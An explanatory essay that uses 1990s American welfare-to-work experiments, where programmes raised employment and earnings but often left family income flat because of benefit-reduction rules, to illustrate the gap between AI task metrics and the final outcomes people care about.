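# Jobs Without Income: What 1990s Welfare-to-Work Experiments Imply for Measuring AI by Task Scores

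## The welfare experiments and the question they raise about AI

Welfare-to-work programmes help people who receive cash benefits to find jobs, or require them to look for one. American states ran many such programmes in the 1980s and 1990s, and researchers tested dozens of them in randomised experiments, mostly on single mothers. One of the programmes, San Diego's Saturation Work Initiative Model (SWIM), began in 1985. It obliged welfare recipients with no child under six to attend a two-week job-search workshop, and those who found nothing went on to work experience and a job club. Bloom and Michalopoulos (2001), in *How Welfare and Work Policies Affect Employment and Income*, give the results for the third year after people entered the study. Of those in the programme, 46.1 per cent worked at some point in the year, against 39.3 per cent of a control group that the lottery had left under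 the old rules. The programme group earned $564 more on average. It also received $707 less in cash welfare. Earnings and welfare together came to $8,202 a year in the control group and $142 less than that in the programme group, a gap small enough to be chance. (The sum leaves out Food Stamps, the federal help with grocery bills.)

The programme put more mothers into work, but after three years their families had no more money than the families left out of it. Someone who counted only the jobs would have expected them to have more. People who test AI systems also count what is quick to count, such as questions answered or minutes saved, and hope that something more important follows. How far the welfare results apply to AI testing depends on what the experiments tested and how.

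### Welfare, work requirements and waivers

The benefit in these studies was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), the main cash welfare programme in the United States until 1996. Congress created it in the 1930s so that needy widows could stay at home with their children. By the late 1960s most of the mothers who received it had divorced, separated or never married, and the programme grew unpopular as views about working mothers changed. States ran it, paid almost half the cost and set the size of the grant. In 1993 a family of three could get $280 a month in Atlanta and $624 in Riverside, California.

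In 1967 Congress first required AFDC parents without preschool children to register for work, but most states did little to enforce this before the 1980s. To speed things up, Congress passed the Family Support Act of 1988, which required every state to run a Job Opportunities and Basic Skills Training programme (JOBS) offering education, training and help in finding work. States also had to enrol a rising share of the parents they could require to take part, from 7 per cent in 1990 to 20 per cent in 1995, according to *Evaluating Welfare Reform* (Besharov, Germanis and Rossi, 1997). The requirement covered mothers of children under six for the first time. But the number of families on AFDC grew by more than a third between 1989 and 1994, to over five million, and many states lacked the money to enforce the requirement strictly.

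A state that wanted to depart from the AFDC rules needed a waiver. Since 1962, Section 1115 of the Social Security Act had let the federal government excuse states from parts of the law so they could run experiments. In January 1992 President Bush promised to make waivers easier and quicker to get, and President Clinton continued the policy. By August 1996, 43 states had AFDC waivers according to Gordon, Jacobson and Fraker's *Approaches to Evaluating Welfare Reform*, or 44 according to Harvey, Camasso and Jagannathan's *Evaluating Welfare Reform Waivers under Section 1115*.

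Wiseman explains in *Welfare reform in the states* that the Bush administration attached two conditions to this permission. The new programme must not raise federal costs, and the state must arrange a rigorous evaluation, which in nearly every case meant assigning families to the old or new rules by lottery. Officials also used the lottery to check costs. They compared federal spending per family in the two groups, and if families under the new rules cost more, the state owed the difference.

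Wiseman doubted that this would produce much knowledge. A state that had to balance its account within a few years had good reason to avoid long training courses, which cost money early and pay off late if at all. It also had good reason to pair any new service with a cut in benefits. Politics also favoured sweeping packages, and a test of a whole package does not show which part worked. Minnesota avoided this last problem by dividing families among four groups under different combinations of rules, but Gordon and colleagues describe its design as unusual.

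Most of the evidence came from experiments that the waiver conditions did not require. Gueron (2015), in *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments*, dates the firm requirement for a lottery to 1992, after the most influential welfare experiments. Gueron was first research director and then president of the Manpower Demonstration Research Corporation (MDRC), the nonprofit organisation that ran many of the studies. By her account, state welfare officials agreed to the earlier experiments because she and her colleagues persuaded them, and in California and Florida senior officials asked for a randomised evaluation themselves and then defended it against public attack. The era ended in August 1996, when Congress abolished AFDC and gave the states block grants to run their own programmes.

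### What a lottery can measure

Random assignment places each eligible person by chance in either a programme group, which is subject to the new rules, or a control group, which is not. If the groups are large enough, they start out alike on average in motivation, schooling and work history, and they then face the same economy. Researchers can therefore attribute a later difference between them to the programme. That difference is the programme's *impact*. An *outcome level* is what participants achieved, without comparison to anyone else.

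Portland, Oregon, ran one of the most successful of the JOBS programmes, and Bloom and Michalopoulos use it to show the arithmetic. In the third year, people in the programme group earned $4,953 on average, counting those who earned nothing. That is the outcome level. People in the control group earned $3,334. The impact is the difference:

$4,953 − $3,334 = $1,619

This is a large effect, equal to nearly half of what the control group earned. Even so, participants would have earned about two-thirds as much without the programme. An office that reported earnings only for the 62.2 per cent of participants who worked during the year could have published an even more flattering figure, $7,963.

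Outcome levels can mislead about which programmes work as well as about how much they achieve. Gueron gives an example from the National Supported Work Demonstration, which from 1975 offered a year of carefully structured paid work to people who had trouble getting any. About two years after they entered the study, 62.6 per cent of the young school dropouts in the programme had jobs, but so did 62.6 per cent of the dropouts in the control group, so the impact was zero. Among mothers on AFDC, 49.1 per cent of those in the programme had jobs, compared with 40.6 per cent of the control group, an impact of 8.5 percentage points. Because the dropouts had the higher employment rate, a manager who went by job placements would have kept them and turned away the mothers, whom the programme helped.

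The method has limits. People in the control groups often found classes or job help elsewhere, so the measured impact is the programme's effect compared with whatever other help was available. A reform that changes how a whole town thinks about welfare also affects the control group, and the comparison misses that part of the effect.

Random assignment cannot show whether the researchers measured the right thing. San Diego's programme raised earnings by $564, but income stayed flat.

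### Two groups of programmes

The experiments covered two different kinds of policy. Of the 29 programmes that Bloom and Michalopoulos review, 20 only required people to look for work, attend classes or training, or do some of each, and reduced the grants of those who refused. These included SWIM, six county versions of California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN), a later Los Angeles programme and one in Florida. The other 11, including Portland's, were part of the National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies (NEWWS), the main federal study of JOBS. A mother who found a job through any of these 20 programmes came under the ordinary AFDC rules, which mostly cut her welfare by a dollar for each further dollar she earned.

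Later packages changed those rules. Between 1994 and 1996, mostly under waivers, states began programmes that also let working parents keep more of their benefit:

- the Minnesota Family Investment Program (MFIP)
- Florida's Family Transition Program (FTP)
- Connecticut's Jobs First
- Vermont's Welfare Restructuring Project (WRP)

The programs differed considerably. Connecticut let parents keep the whole grant until their earnings reached the federal poverty line, while Vermont made only a modest allowance for earnings. Florida and Connecticut, unlike Minnesota, also put a time limit on cash aid.

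The finding that income stayed flat comes mainly from programmes that only imposed work requirements. Bloom and Michalopoulos conclude that these programmes usually left families no better off than they would have been otherwise. MDRC's overview of its own studies, *Evaluations of State Welfare-to-Work Programs*, likewise reports little change in income or hardship except where a programme supplemented earnings. Much of the evidence for flat income comes from requirements that left the AFDC benefit formula unchanged, some of them tested well before 1992, while Minnesota's waiver programme raised both employment and income. "Jobs without income" is therefore an inaccurate summary of the 1990s waiver experiments.

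The evaluators measured income as well as employment. They took earnings from state unemployment-insurance records and benefits from welfare records, added the value of Food Stamps in most studies, and published the total beside the employment figures, which is the only reason the puzzle is known.

### Where the counting stopped

Those who ran the programmes day to day had much less information. GAO's *Welfare to Work* (1995), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, examined how the Department of Health and Human Services monitored JOBS, a programme that had by then cost federal and state governments about $8 billion. Six years after the Family Support Act, the department held states accountable for how many people took part and how much they spent on priority groups, but not for whether anyone found work. Its monthly sample left out people who had been in a job for more than two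 months and were no longer active in the programme, so it could not show whether the jobs lasted.

When the department drafted the JOBS rules in 1989, it chose to collect few outcome figures, partly because such figures do not show what a programme has caused. That is true, but a count of people in classes shows even less about a programme's effects.

Most states also tracked, on their own initiative, how many participants started jobs and at what hourly wage. In the 27 states that could supply annual figures, about 21 per cent of participants found work in 1993. GAO cautioned that a growing economy or people's own efforts might explain such a figure as much as JOBS did. As examples of better measures, GAO suggested counting how many people start work, leave AFDC and are still employed after six months, but a mother could count as a success on all three and have no more money than before.

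Public debate was similarly limited. Gueron recalls governors in the 1980s telling the press that they had moved tens of thousands of people off welfare and into jobs. Officials in the states with experiments had to defend impacts of 5 to 10 percentage points against those totals, and begged the researchers for political cover. Reporters and congressional staff came to understand the difference between an outcome level and an impact, but governors kept competing with whichever numbers suited them.

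Judging the programmes only by jobs and caseloads was not always a mistake, however. Nearly all the reforms aimed to make families rely less on welfare, and some state governments wanted that for its own sake or to save money. San Diego's programme succeeded by that standard. Its income figure is disappointing only to people who wanted the families to have more to live on, though many people did want that.

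### Task metrics and final outcomes

For AI, a *task metric* is a score for how well or how fast an AI system, or a person using one, does a defined task. A *final outcome* is the result somebody hoped to get by having the task done. As with welfare, what counts as final depends on who is asking and what they want.

When a pupil does a page of algebra homework with a chatbot's help, the share of answers she gets right is a task metric. If the point of the homework is to learn algebra, the final outcome is what she can do later in an exam without the chatbot. The page looks the same whether she studied the worked answers and understood the method or copied them out.

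Another example is a programmer who asks a coding assistant to repair the checkout page of a shop's website. The task metric is whether the new code passes the automatic tests. The shop's owner wants customers to be able to pay, next month as well as today, and wants the next programmer to understand the code. A repair that passes every test may achieve all of that, or it may leave a colleague with an afternoon of tidying up that the test score doesn't measure.

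Right answers and passed tests correspond here to jobs in San Diego, and the exam and the working checkout correspond to family income. These measures are alike only in the positions they occupy. In San Diego, a benefit formula linked jobs to income and offset most of the gain. No such formula governs what a pupil learns from her homework, and whether anything in the use of AI has a similar effect is an empirical question.

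Such evidence is in one respect harder to get for AI than it was for welfare. Gueron remarks that welfare researchers had an advantage because the results policymakers cared about came in dollars and percentages, mostly within a few years. In fields such as education, she writes, studies often rely on "intermediate or proximate measures" that are uncertain stand-ins for the real goal. Many tests of AI have the same problem. Researchers can score an AI on a set of questions in an afternoon, but the examination is months away and the shop's owner may never report back. The question, then, is whether a rise in a task metric is evidence that the final outcome has improved.

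## How benefit rules cancelled a gain in earnings

When a mother on welfare found a job, the welfare office recalculated her grant. It started from the maximum for a family of her size, ignored a set amount of her earnings (the *disregard*) and subtracted some share of the rest:

grant = maximum grant − benefit reduction rate × (earnings − disregard)

The grant could not fall below zero, and a mother who earned less than the disregard kept the maximum grant. For anyone who earned more, the rate at which earnings reduced the grant mattered most. *The Role of Randomized Field Trials in Social Science Research* (Moffitt, 2003) gives the example of an extra $100 of earnings. At a rate of 100 per cent, the grant falls by $100 and the family is no richer, while at 50 per cent the family keeps $50. Economists often call this a tax rate because it reduces the reward for working, as a tax does.

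### AFDC after 1981

Before the reforms of the late 1960s, AFDC cut a family's benefit by a dollar for every dollar it earned. Congress then let recipients keep the first $30 they earned each month, and a third of the rest, without losing benefits. In 1981 it restricted the one-third allowance to the first four months of a job. The flat allowances changed a little later on, but the four-month limit stayed in place. It still appears in a Wisconsin manual for a form of Medicaid that follows the AFDC rules of July 1996.

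*The Los Angeles Jobs-First GAIN Evaluation* (Freedman, Knab and colleagues, 2000) sets out the full federal schedule. For a mother's first four months of work, the welfare office ignored $120 of her monthly earnings and a third of the rest. For the next eight months it ignored only the $120, and after a year only $90. So after four months of work, she lost a dollar of welfare for every dollar she earned above the flat allowance.

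Suppose she had two children, earned $375 a month and could get a maximum grant of $565, the Los Angeles figure for mid-1997. In her first four months at work, the federal rules would have counted $170 of her wages against the grant, leaving $395. In the fifth month the grant would have dropped to $310, and after a year to $280. Her wages and grant together would have fallen from $770 a month to $655 while she did the same job for the same pay.

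### One hundred dollars in 1996

Other payments changed with her wages too. In 1996, the last year of AFDC, the Food Stamp programme counted four-fifths of a family's earnings and all of its cash welfare as income, and cut the benefit by 30 cents for each dollar of that income, so a smaller welfare grant meant more Food Stamps. She also paid 7.65 per cent of her wages in payroll tax, which finances Social Security and Medicare. The federal Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-wage workers through the tax system, added 40 cents to each dollar earned by a parent with low annual earnings and two or more children.

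The table follows an extra $100 through these rules for such a parent, once she had used up the flat disregard.

| | In the first four months of work | After four months | After the grant has reached zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | +$100.00 | +$100.00 | +$100.00 |
| Cash welfare | −$66.67 | −$100.00 | $0.00 |
| Food Stamps | −$4.00 | +$6.00 | −$24.00 |
| Payroll tax | −$7.65 | −$7.65 | −$7.65 |
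| Tax credit | +$40.00 | +$40.00 | +$40.00 |
| Left with the family | $61.68 | $38.35 | $108.35 |

(A Food Stamp deduction for high housing costs, left out here, could make the Food Stamp changes up to half as large again.)

After four months she kept $38.35 of the $100, all of it from the tax credit, which most families received as a lump sum after filing a tax return. In the month she earned the money, she was $1.65 worse off, even before paying for bus fares or a babysitter.

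Her position improved sharply once the grant had ended. In a state with low benefits, the grant ended at low earnings, so there was less welfare to lose. Bloom and Michalopoulos use this to explain why similar earnings gains led to very different welfare losses. In Atlanta, a programme that sent people straight to job search raised third-year earnings by $508 and cut welfare by only $172. San Diego's SWIM raised earnings by a similar amount but cut welfare by about four times as much.

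All these rates were public, so anyone could have worked out in advance that a mother on AFDC would keep little of an extra dollar she earned. But the rates could not show how many mothers would take jobs because of a programme, how long the jobs would last, or what would happen to mothers who found none.

### The second year in Los Angeles

Los Angeles Jobs-First GAIN ran from 1995 to 1998 and urged welfare recipients to take a job quickly, even a badly paid one. Newcomers attended a six-hour motivational session, and most of those who then took part in a programme activity joined a three-week job club. In 1996 a lottery assigned 15,683 single parents to the programme or to a control group.

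California's benefit rules were by then more generous than the federal ones. In 1993 the California Department of Social Services told counties that the state had waived the time limits on the disregards. The state also subtracted counted earnings from a figure higher than the maximum grant. A mother who earned $375 a month could therefore keep her whole $565 grant. Above $375, she lost 67 cents of the grant for each extra dollar she earned, and the grant ended only when she earned more than $1,221 a month. These rules also covered the control group, so they are not part of the programme's impact, but they did affect how much of any extra earnings a family kept. From January 1998 both groups came under a newer formula, which excluded the first $225 of monthly earnings and half of the rest.

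The averages for the second year, which Bloom and Michalopoulos and Freedman and colleagues report, include people who earned nothing:

| | Programme group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $4,807 | $3,938 | +$869 |
| Cash welfare | $3,729 | $4,269 | −$540 |
| Food Stamps | $1,520 | $1,713 | −$192 |
| Income from these three | $10,056 | $9,920 | +$136 |
| Tax credit less payroll tax | $412 | $342 | +$70 |
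| Income including tax credit and payroll tax | $10,468 | $10,262 | +$206 |

(Rounding accounts for differences of a dollar.)

Recipients lost 62 cents of each extra dollar of earnings to lower cash welfare and 22 cents to lower Food Stamps, which left 16 cents. The tax credit, after payroll tax, raised that to about 24 cents. The $136 gain could be due to chance, and the $206 gain is statistically significant only by the loosest of the usual standards.

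Food Stamps fell by $192, more than the benefit rules alone would have caused. At the ordinary rates, $869 more in earnings would have reduced Food Stamps by about $209, and $540 less in cash welfare would have raised them by about $162, for a net loss of about $50. Some mothers who left cash welfare may also have stopped claiming Food Stamps. In the last quarter of the study, the programme had lowered the share of families on cash welfare by 4.6 percentage points and the share on Food Stamps by 4.2 points.

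The tax credit's contribution was small for a payment worth up to 40 per cent of earnings, partly because more than 40 per cent of the families had only one child, for whom the 1998 credit was worth at most 34 per cent. The credit also stopped growing at annual earnings of $6,680 for a family with one child and $9,390 for a larger one, and many of those who worked earned more than that. The researchers also assumed, in line with national studies, that some eligible families would not receive it. Even if every worker had had two children and earnings in the range where the credit was still rising, it could have added no more than $348 to the programme's impact, which is 40 per cent of the $869 gain in earnings. Most of the credit went to people who would have worked anyway, and the control group received almost as much of it as the programme group.

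A survey of 746 of the parents gave a more favourable result. It counted child support, disability benefits and other income that the official records missed, and found that the programme group's income in the last month of the second year was $86, or 9 per cent, higher than the control group's. That estimate is probably somewhat high, because control-group members left more of their jobs out of their answers. Freedman and colleagues also made a broader estimate that added employers' fringe benefits and the tax credit, and subtracted taxes, child-care costs and lost benefits, including medical coverage. By that estimate, the families gained about $400 over the two years.

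### Why a full-time job still paid

An example from Bloom and Michalopoulos seems to contradict this. In 1998 a single mother of two in Los Angeles who did not work would have received about $9,984 a year in cash welfare and Food Stamps. If she had worked 35 hours a week at $6.50 an hour, she would have earned about $11,800, and the tax credit less payroll tax would have added nearly $3,000, leaving her about $4,800 better off. That figure excludes any benefits she could still claim, and California would have kept paying her some cash welfare at those wages.

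Both calculations are right. The example compares the same mother with a full year's work and with none. The impact compares the averages of two groups, each of which included people who worked and people who did not. In the second year, 58 per cent of the programme group worked at some point, while 50.2 per cent of the control group did so without the programme's help. The programme therefore raised the share who worked by 7.8 percentage points. If its only effect had been to move 7.8 mothers in every hundred from no work to the job in the example, average income would have risen by about $375.

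The actual gain of $206 was smaller partly because few of the new workers had a job like that all year. Members of the programme group who worked at all in the second year earned an average of about $8,300, well short of $11,800. Bloom and Michalopoulos blame low-wage and part-time jobs for the weak income results of work requirements generally, but in Los Angeles short spells of work seem to have mattered more than short hours. Although about four in five of those with jobs at the end of the second year worked at least 30 hours a week, more than a third of those who had started work in the first year were jobless by the end of the second. Over the whole year, the programme added only about three to four weeks to the time people spent in work.

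Under the benefit rules, work was therefore still worthwhile for a mother who could find and keep a steady full-time job. But the programme could produce only a modest average gain in earnings, and the rules cancelled most of it.

The offset also depended on whose earnings rose. In Butte County, California, the GAIN programme raised annual earnings by well over $1,000 in the second and third years but did not reduce welfare. Bloom and Michalopoulos suggest that it mainly helped people who would have left welfare anyway and had no grant left to lose.

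### Losses outside the formula

In San Diego, SWIM cut welfare payments by more than it raised earnings. The benefit formula alone cannot account for this, because even at a reduction rate of 100 per cent, recipients lose only one dollar of benefits for each extra dollar they earn. Bloom and Michalopoulos found the same in a number of programmes and offer several possible reasons.

One is the *sanction*, a cut in the grant of someone who did not attend a required programme activity. In Los Angeles, case managers began formal proceedings against about 80 per cent of single parents and sanctioned about 30 per cent, compared with 5 per cent under the county's previous programme. The county removed the mother from the grant but kept paying for her children, so the family's income fell although her earnings had not changed.

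Some mothers also left welfare without taking a new job. Some may have decided that the money was not worth the meetings and warnings. Others may have lost their payments because the new requirements exposed a job they had not reported. If that job was already in the state's wage records, their recorded earnings would not have risen.

The national evaluation, NEWWS, tracked the share of a five-year period that people spent with neither recorded work nor cash welfare. Five of the ten programmes with figures increased this share. In Grand Rapids, Michigan, the programme that put job search first raised it from 17.3 to 21.5 per cent. In Riverside, California, the programme that put education first raised it from 28.0 to 32.2 per cent. The programmes in these two cities also lowered total income the most.

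Not all of these people were destitute. The wage records missed jobs in other states and work off the books, and more than 40 per cent of the control-group members surveyed in Grand Rapids and Riverside lived with someone else who worked. The programmes also did not create most of this group, since the control groups spent nearly as much time without either source of income. Still, an increase of four percentage points is large compared with these programmes' effects on employment. These departures would have counted as successes in a tally of closed welfare cases and would not have appeared in a tally of people in jobs.

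### How a supplement changed the result

Minnesota's waiver programme, MFIP, changed the formula itself. It merged AFDC and Food Stamps into one payment with one set of rules, so a family no longer faced separate cuts in each. When a mother went to work, the state raised her basic grant by 20 per cent to cover the costs of working and ignored 38 per cent of her earnings, according to Atlantic General's *Minnesota Family Investment Program*, a short online summary. For a working mother the calculation became:

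grant = 1.2 × basic grant − 0.62 × earnings

When she earned an extra $100, she now lost $62 in benefits and kept $38 before tax and the tax credit, compared with $6 under AFDC after four months. After payroll tax and the 1996 credit for two children, she kept about $70, compared with $38 under AFDC. Her starting grant was also higher, and the 38 per cent allowance did not run out after four months.

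The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Evidence Summary for the Minnesota Family Investment Program (MFIP)* (2017) states that families kept full benefits until their income reached 140 per cent of the poverty line. But the program ignored only 38 per cent of earnings, so the payment must have shrunk well before that point, though it lasted much longer than an AFDC grant. MDRC's *Effects on Adults* adds that the state paid child-care providers directly, so mothers did not have to pay first and claim the money back.

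MFIP also required long-term recipients who worked less than 30 hours a week to use services that helped them find jobs, and refusal could cost them 10 per cent of their grant, The American Prospect (2000) reported. The program raised employment and income mainly among long-term recipients, at extra cost to the government.

Bloom and Michalopoulos calculate how much the new rules added to the income of a typical mother earning $6 an hour. She had about $250 a month more than under the old rules if she worked 20 hours a week, but only about $150 more if she worked 40. Under the old rules, a full-time worker had usually already lost her whole welfare grant, so further earnings reduced only her Food Stamps. Under MFIP, she still lost 62 cents of each additional dollar. The supplement made any job pay better than welfare, but it reduced the reward for moving from part-time to full-time work.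 A version of MFIP without the work requirements increased only part-time work.

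## What the experiments found about jobs, earnings and income

Under the benefit rules, a mother could earn more and have no more to live on. The best evidence on how often this happened comes from NEWWS, the national evaluation, which tested 11 programmes in seven places. Researchers followed people for five years through state wage and benefit records. They calculated income by adding earnings, cash welfare, Food Stamps and an estimate of the tax credit, then subtracting payroll tax. They assumed that four in five workers received the credit.

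### Five years in the national evaluation

The table gives the five-year totals for ten of the programmes. Oklahoma City had no comparable figures.

| Programme | Income, control group | Impact on income | Change in earnings as a share of income (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, job search first | $39,987 | +$1,152 | +3.5 |
| Atlanta, education first | $39,987 | +$1,133 | +3.0 |
| Grand Rapids, job search first | $42,172 | −$1,433 | +3.9 |
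| Grand Rapids, education first | $42,172 | −$1,247 | +2.3 |
| Riverside, job search first | $39,804 | −$875 | +5.5 |
| Riverside, education first | $38,311 | −$2,387 | +3.5 |
| Columbus, one caseworker per family | $44,478 | −$441 | +4.3 |
| Columbus, separate caseworkers for benefits and jobs | $44,478 | −$246 | +2.6 |
| Detroit | $47,685 | +$571 | +2.7 |
| Portland | $41,807 | +$1,870 | +6.8 |

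Earnings became a larger share of income in all ten programmes. In Portland the share rose from 38.7 to 45.5 per cent. Total income changed much less, rising in some programmes and falling in others. Portland had the largest gain in total income, about a dollar a day.

Only two of the ten income results are statistically significant, and both are losses. The loss in Grand Rapids' job-search programme meets only the loosest of the usual standards, and chance alone would produce about one such result in ten. The loss in Riverside's education-first programme is much harder to attribute to chance. It meets the strictest standard, and the programme group had less income than the control group in all five years.

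The gains in Atlanta and Portland narrowly missed the loosest standard for statistical significance and may well be real. In Atlanta, income was significantly higher only in some of the first four years. In Portland, the programme group's income was still $470 higher than the control group's in the fifth year, though that difference could be due to chance. *Consequences of Welfare Reform* (Grogger, Karoly and Klerman, 2002), a review for the federal government by the research organisation RAND, shows that by that year the only significant effect on income at any site was a loss in Riverside.

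In Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, a lottery also decided whether people had to start with job search or with classes. Job search raised earnings more in the first year, but by the third year the two approaches had similar effects. Over five years, average income under the two approaches differed by $19 in Atlanta and $186 in Grand Rapids. The choice mattered more for people who had not finished high school. Those who started with job search received nearly $1,000 more over five years, averaged across the three sites, than those who started with classes, though in Grand Rapids and Riverside both groups received less than the control group.

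### Similar job gains, different incomes

Earlier programmes that only imposed work requirements had more varied results. The table compares three of them with two programmes from the national evaluation, Grand Rapids and Portland. It shows second-year impacts, taken from Bloom and Michalopoulos, for people who had received welfare before they entered the study.

| Programme | Share who worked (percentage points) | Earnings | Cash welfare | Income |
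|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego SWIM | +9.2 | +$780 | −$862 | −$81 |
| Riverside GAIN | +15.8 | +$1,522 | −$851 | +$601 |
| Butte GAIN | +8.9 | +$1,391 | +$13 | +$1,466 |
| Grand Rapids, job search first | +6 | +$421 | −$718 | −$443 |
| Portland | +13.0 | +$1,289 | −$803 | +$189 |

(Income includes Food Stamps except in San Diego. The income changes in San Diego and Portland could be due to chance.)

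The programmes in Butte and San Diego raised employment by almost the same amount, but income rose by nearly $1,500 in Butte and not at all in San Diego. Butte's families kept the whole gain because their benefits did not fall. The Butte study included only 843 people in a rural county, but the income gain was large enough that it probably wasn't due to chance, and it was even larger in the third year.

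Riverside GAIN focused more on employment than the other five California programmes in its study, and its staff told people to accept any job they were offered. Families kept about 40 cents of each extra dollar they earned, and their income was higher in the first and third years. Portland's staff encouraged people to hold out for a full-time job that paid more than the minimum wage and came with fringe benefits. Portland participants who worked earned more per hour than workers in the control group, which was not true in Riverside. But Portland's families kept only about 15 cents of each extra dollar, partly because they lost about $300 a year in Food Stamps.

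Riverside's success in the GAIN study was a poor guide to how the county's next programme would affect income. In 1991, three years after that study began, the county started the job-search programme that NEWWS tested. In its second year, the programme raised earnings by $602 but lowered income by $376. Local unemployment had risen from 5.7 per cent at the start of the GAIN study to 11.7 per cent at the start of the later one, and the later study included few people who were new to welfare.

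Riverside and Butte were also unusual among the GAIN counties. In the other four, the second-year effect on income ranged from a $386 loss in Los Angeles, which was statistically significant only by the loosest standard, to a $373 gain in Alameda, which could be due to chance.

### Programmes that added to earnings

Programmes that supplemented earnings could raise income even when earnings did not rise. The next table, also from Bloom and Michalopoulos, gives annual impacts for five programmes and one variant.

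| Programme | Earnings, year 2 | Benefits, year 2 | Income, year 2 | Earnings, year 3 | Benefits, year 3 | Income, year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minnesota MFIP, full version | +$865 | +$574 | +$1,439 | +$571 | +$614 | +$1,185 |
| Minnesota MFIP, incentives only | −$200 | +$1,160 | +$960 | −$191 | +$1,165 | +$973 |
| Canada SSP | +$940 | +$805 | +$1,745 | +$649 | +$800 | +$1,449 |
| Connecticut Jobs First | +$864 | +$383 | +$1,362 | +$730 | −$515 | +$175 |
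| Florida FTP | +$648 | −$108 | +$374 | +$915 | −$293 | +$521 |
| Vermont WRP | +$151 | −$101 | +$91 | +$575 | −$358 | +$199 |

(The Minnesota and Canada figures cover long-term recipients. Benefits include Food Stamps in Minnesota and the earnings supplement in Canada. In the last three programmes, Food Stamps count only towards income.)

Minnesota tested its new benefit rules with and without the requirement to work or use job services. Under the rules alone, some people started work while others cut their hours, so average earnings hardly changed. Although income rose by about $1,000 a year, an evaluator who looked only at earnings would have called this version a failure.

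Adding the work requirement raised earnings by about another $700 a year, mainly through full-time jobs. It added much less to income, because families' benefits shrank as their earnings rose. The full version reduced the share of long-term recipients in poverty by 12 percentage points, though most remained poor.

Canada's Self-Sufficiency Project (SSP) began in 1992 in New Brunswick and part of British Columbia. It paid a supplement to parents who had been on welfare for at least a year, if they left welfare and worked at least 30 hours a week:

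supplement = ½ × (target earnings − actual earnings)

A parent could draw the supplement for up to three years. At $6 an hour, someone who worked 20 hours a week was no better off than under the ordinary welfare rules, while someone who worked 40 hours was about $450 a month better off. Minnesota's programme had rewarded part-time work, and the hours rule avoided this. In the programme group, 20.9 per cent of people kept a full-time job for at least a year, compared with 10.4 per cent of the control group, and part-time work fell.

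Both programmes raised income by paying out more in benefits, which cost the government money. A waiver let a state change its benefit rules, but families gained only if the new rules were generous enough, and Vermont's offered much less. By the third year, Vermont's full programme, which required people to work after 30 months on welfare, had raised the share in work by 11.2 percentage points, but lower welfare payments offset most of the extra earnings. A version with only the incentives had almost no effect on work or income in the state's records.

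### When time limits took effect

In Connecticut's Jobs First programme, the income gain fell much more than the earnings gain between the second and third years. In the second year, the programme raised earnings by $864 and income by $1,362. In the third year, it raised earnings by $730, but the income gain was only $175, which could be due to chance.

The difference was a 21-month limit on cash aid. Until then, a working mother could keep her full grant as long as she earned less than the poverty line. When the limit took effect, many lost the grant, and the programme went from raising average welfare payments to cutting them. Grogger and colleagues report that the gain in income fell from $266 in the seventh quarter to $150 in the eighth, when the first families reached the limit, and to $16 in the tenth.

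Average income did not fall below the control group's in the third year, largely because of how Connecticut applied the time limit. The state gave six-month extensions to almost everyone who earned less than a standard grant. Most of those it cut off earned too much to have qualified for AFDC, so although they lost a large benefit, their income fell only to about what it would have been under the old rules.

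Florida's Family Transition Program (FTP) raised income by less, because the state's grants were low and its staff sometimes urged working parents to leave welfare and save their remaining months of benefits. The income gain lasted through the third year, then faded as more families reached the time limit. By early in the fifth year, the programme group had slightly less income than the control group, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

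Neither study compared the same programme with and without a time limit, so other causes are possible. Gains from welfare programmes might fade within three years even without a limit, although Minnesota's full programme, which had no limit, raised income by almost as much in the third year as in the first.

### The other waiver evaluations

Grogger and colleagues reviewed 34 randomised studies, including waiver evaluations by other research organisations, and found a similar pattern. Work requirements under the old AFDC formula had little effect on income, while generous supplements raised it. But few states offered supplements as generous as Minnesota's, and most of the other waiver programmes had little or no effect on income.

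- In Michigan, income among people already on welfare rose by $118 a year, or 1.3 per cent.
- In Iowa, their income was $33 a month higher after one year, but only $12 higher after two, which could be chance.
- California let working parents keep more of their earnings but also cut basic benefits. By the third year income was $3 a month lower than in the control group.
- Arizona, Delaware, Indiana and Virginia combined time limits with other reforms and produced no significant change in income.

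The last of these results may understate the reforms' effects. In three of the four states, many people in the control group wrongly believed that the time limit applied to them too. If they changed their behaviour as a result, the two groups would have differed less.

Studies of national survey data found somewhat more favourable results. Two in the RAND review found that waivers raised family income by about 6 per cent among women who had not finished high school. Unlike the experiments, these studies could count women whom the reforms deterred from applying for welfare. But they had to use statistical adjustment to separate the reforms' effects from those of a strong economy, and they left out Food Stamps, so their income figures would not show any loss of that benefit.

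### What happened to the children

If more money or a working parent improved children's lives, the benefit might appear at school. *How Welfare and Work Policies Affect Children* (Morris, Huston and colleagues) describes several ways parents' work and income could affect children. Supporters of work requirements hoped that working parents would be role models and bring routine to family life. But work could also stress parents and leave them less time to supervise their children. Extra income might help children whether or not it came from a job.

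Bloom and Michalopoulos report that the work requirements tested in NEWWS and in Los Angeles had few effects on children after two years, some good and some bad. Primary-school children did better at school and behaved better when their parents were in MFIP, SSP or New Hope, a Milwaukee programme that supplemented the earnings of parents who worked full time.

These programmes differed in more than income, since New Hope also subsidised child care and health insurance, which might have helped children directly. The comparison within Minnesota is more informative because a lottery determined which version of the programme each family joined. The incentives alone improved children's behaviour and schoolwork, although average earnings hardly changed. Adding the work requirement put more parents into jobs but did not help the children further. For this age group, the benefit therefore seems to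 have come from income rather than employment.

The results for teenagers were worse. Those in SSP committed more minor offences than teenagers in the control group, and those in Florida's FTP did worse at school. Bloom and Michalopoulos suggest that working parents may have supervised them less. Florida's programme also harmed children in the families least likely to stay on welfare for long. Income cannot explain this result, because those families' income rose and they had the largest gains in employment and earnings.

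Grogger and colleagues also link generous supplements to better behaviour among school-age children and more problems among teenagers, but they consider most of this evidence limited. Income predicted younger children's outcomes better than employment did, but it was a poor predictor for teenagers.

### What the income measure missed

The evaluators' measure of income left out child support and disability benefits, and it did not subtract what mothers spent on child care or travel to work. A mother whose recorded income stayed level after she took a job could therefore have had less to spend than before.

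Other gaps in the data made the programmes look worse than they were. State wage records missed some jobs, while welfare records captured benefits more completely. If a mother left welfare for a job missing from the wage records, the researchers counted the benefits she lost but not the wages she gained. This may explain some of the apparent income losses.

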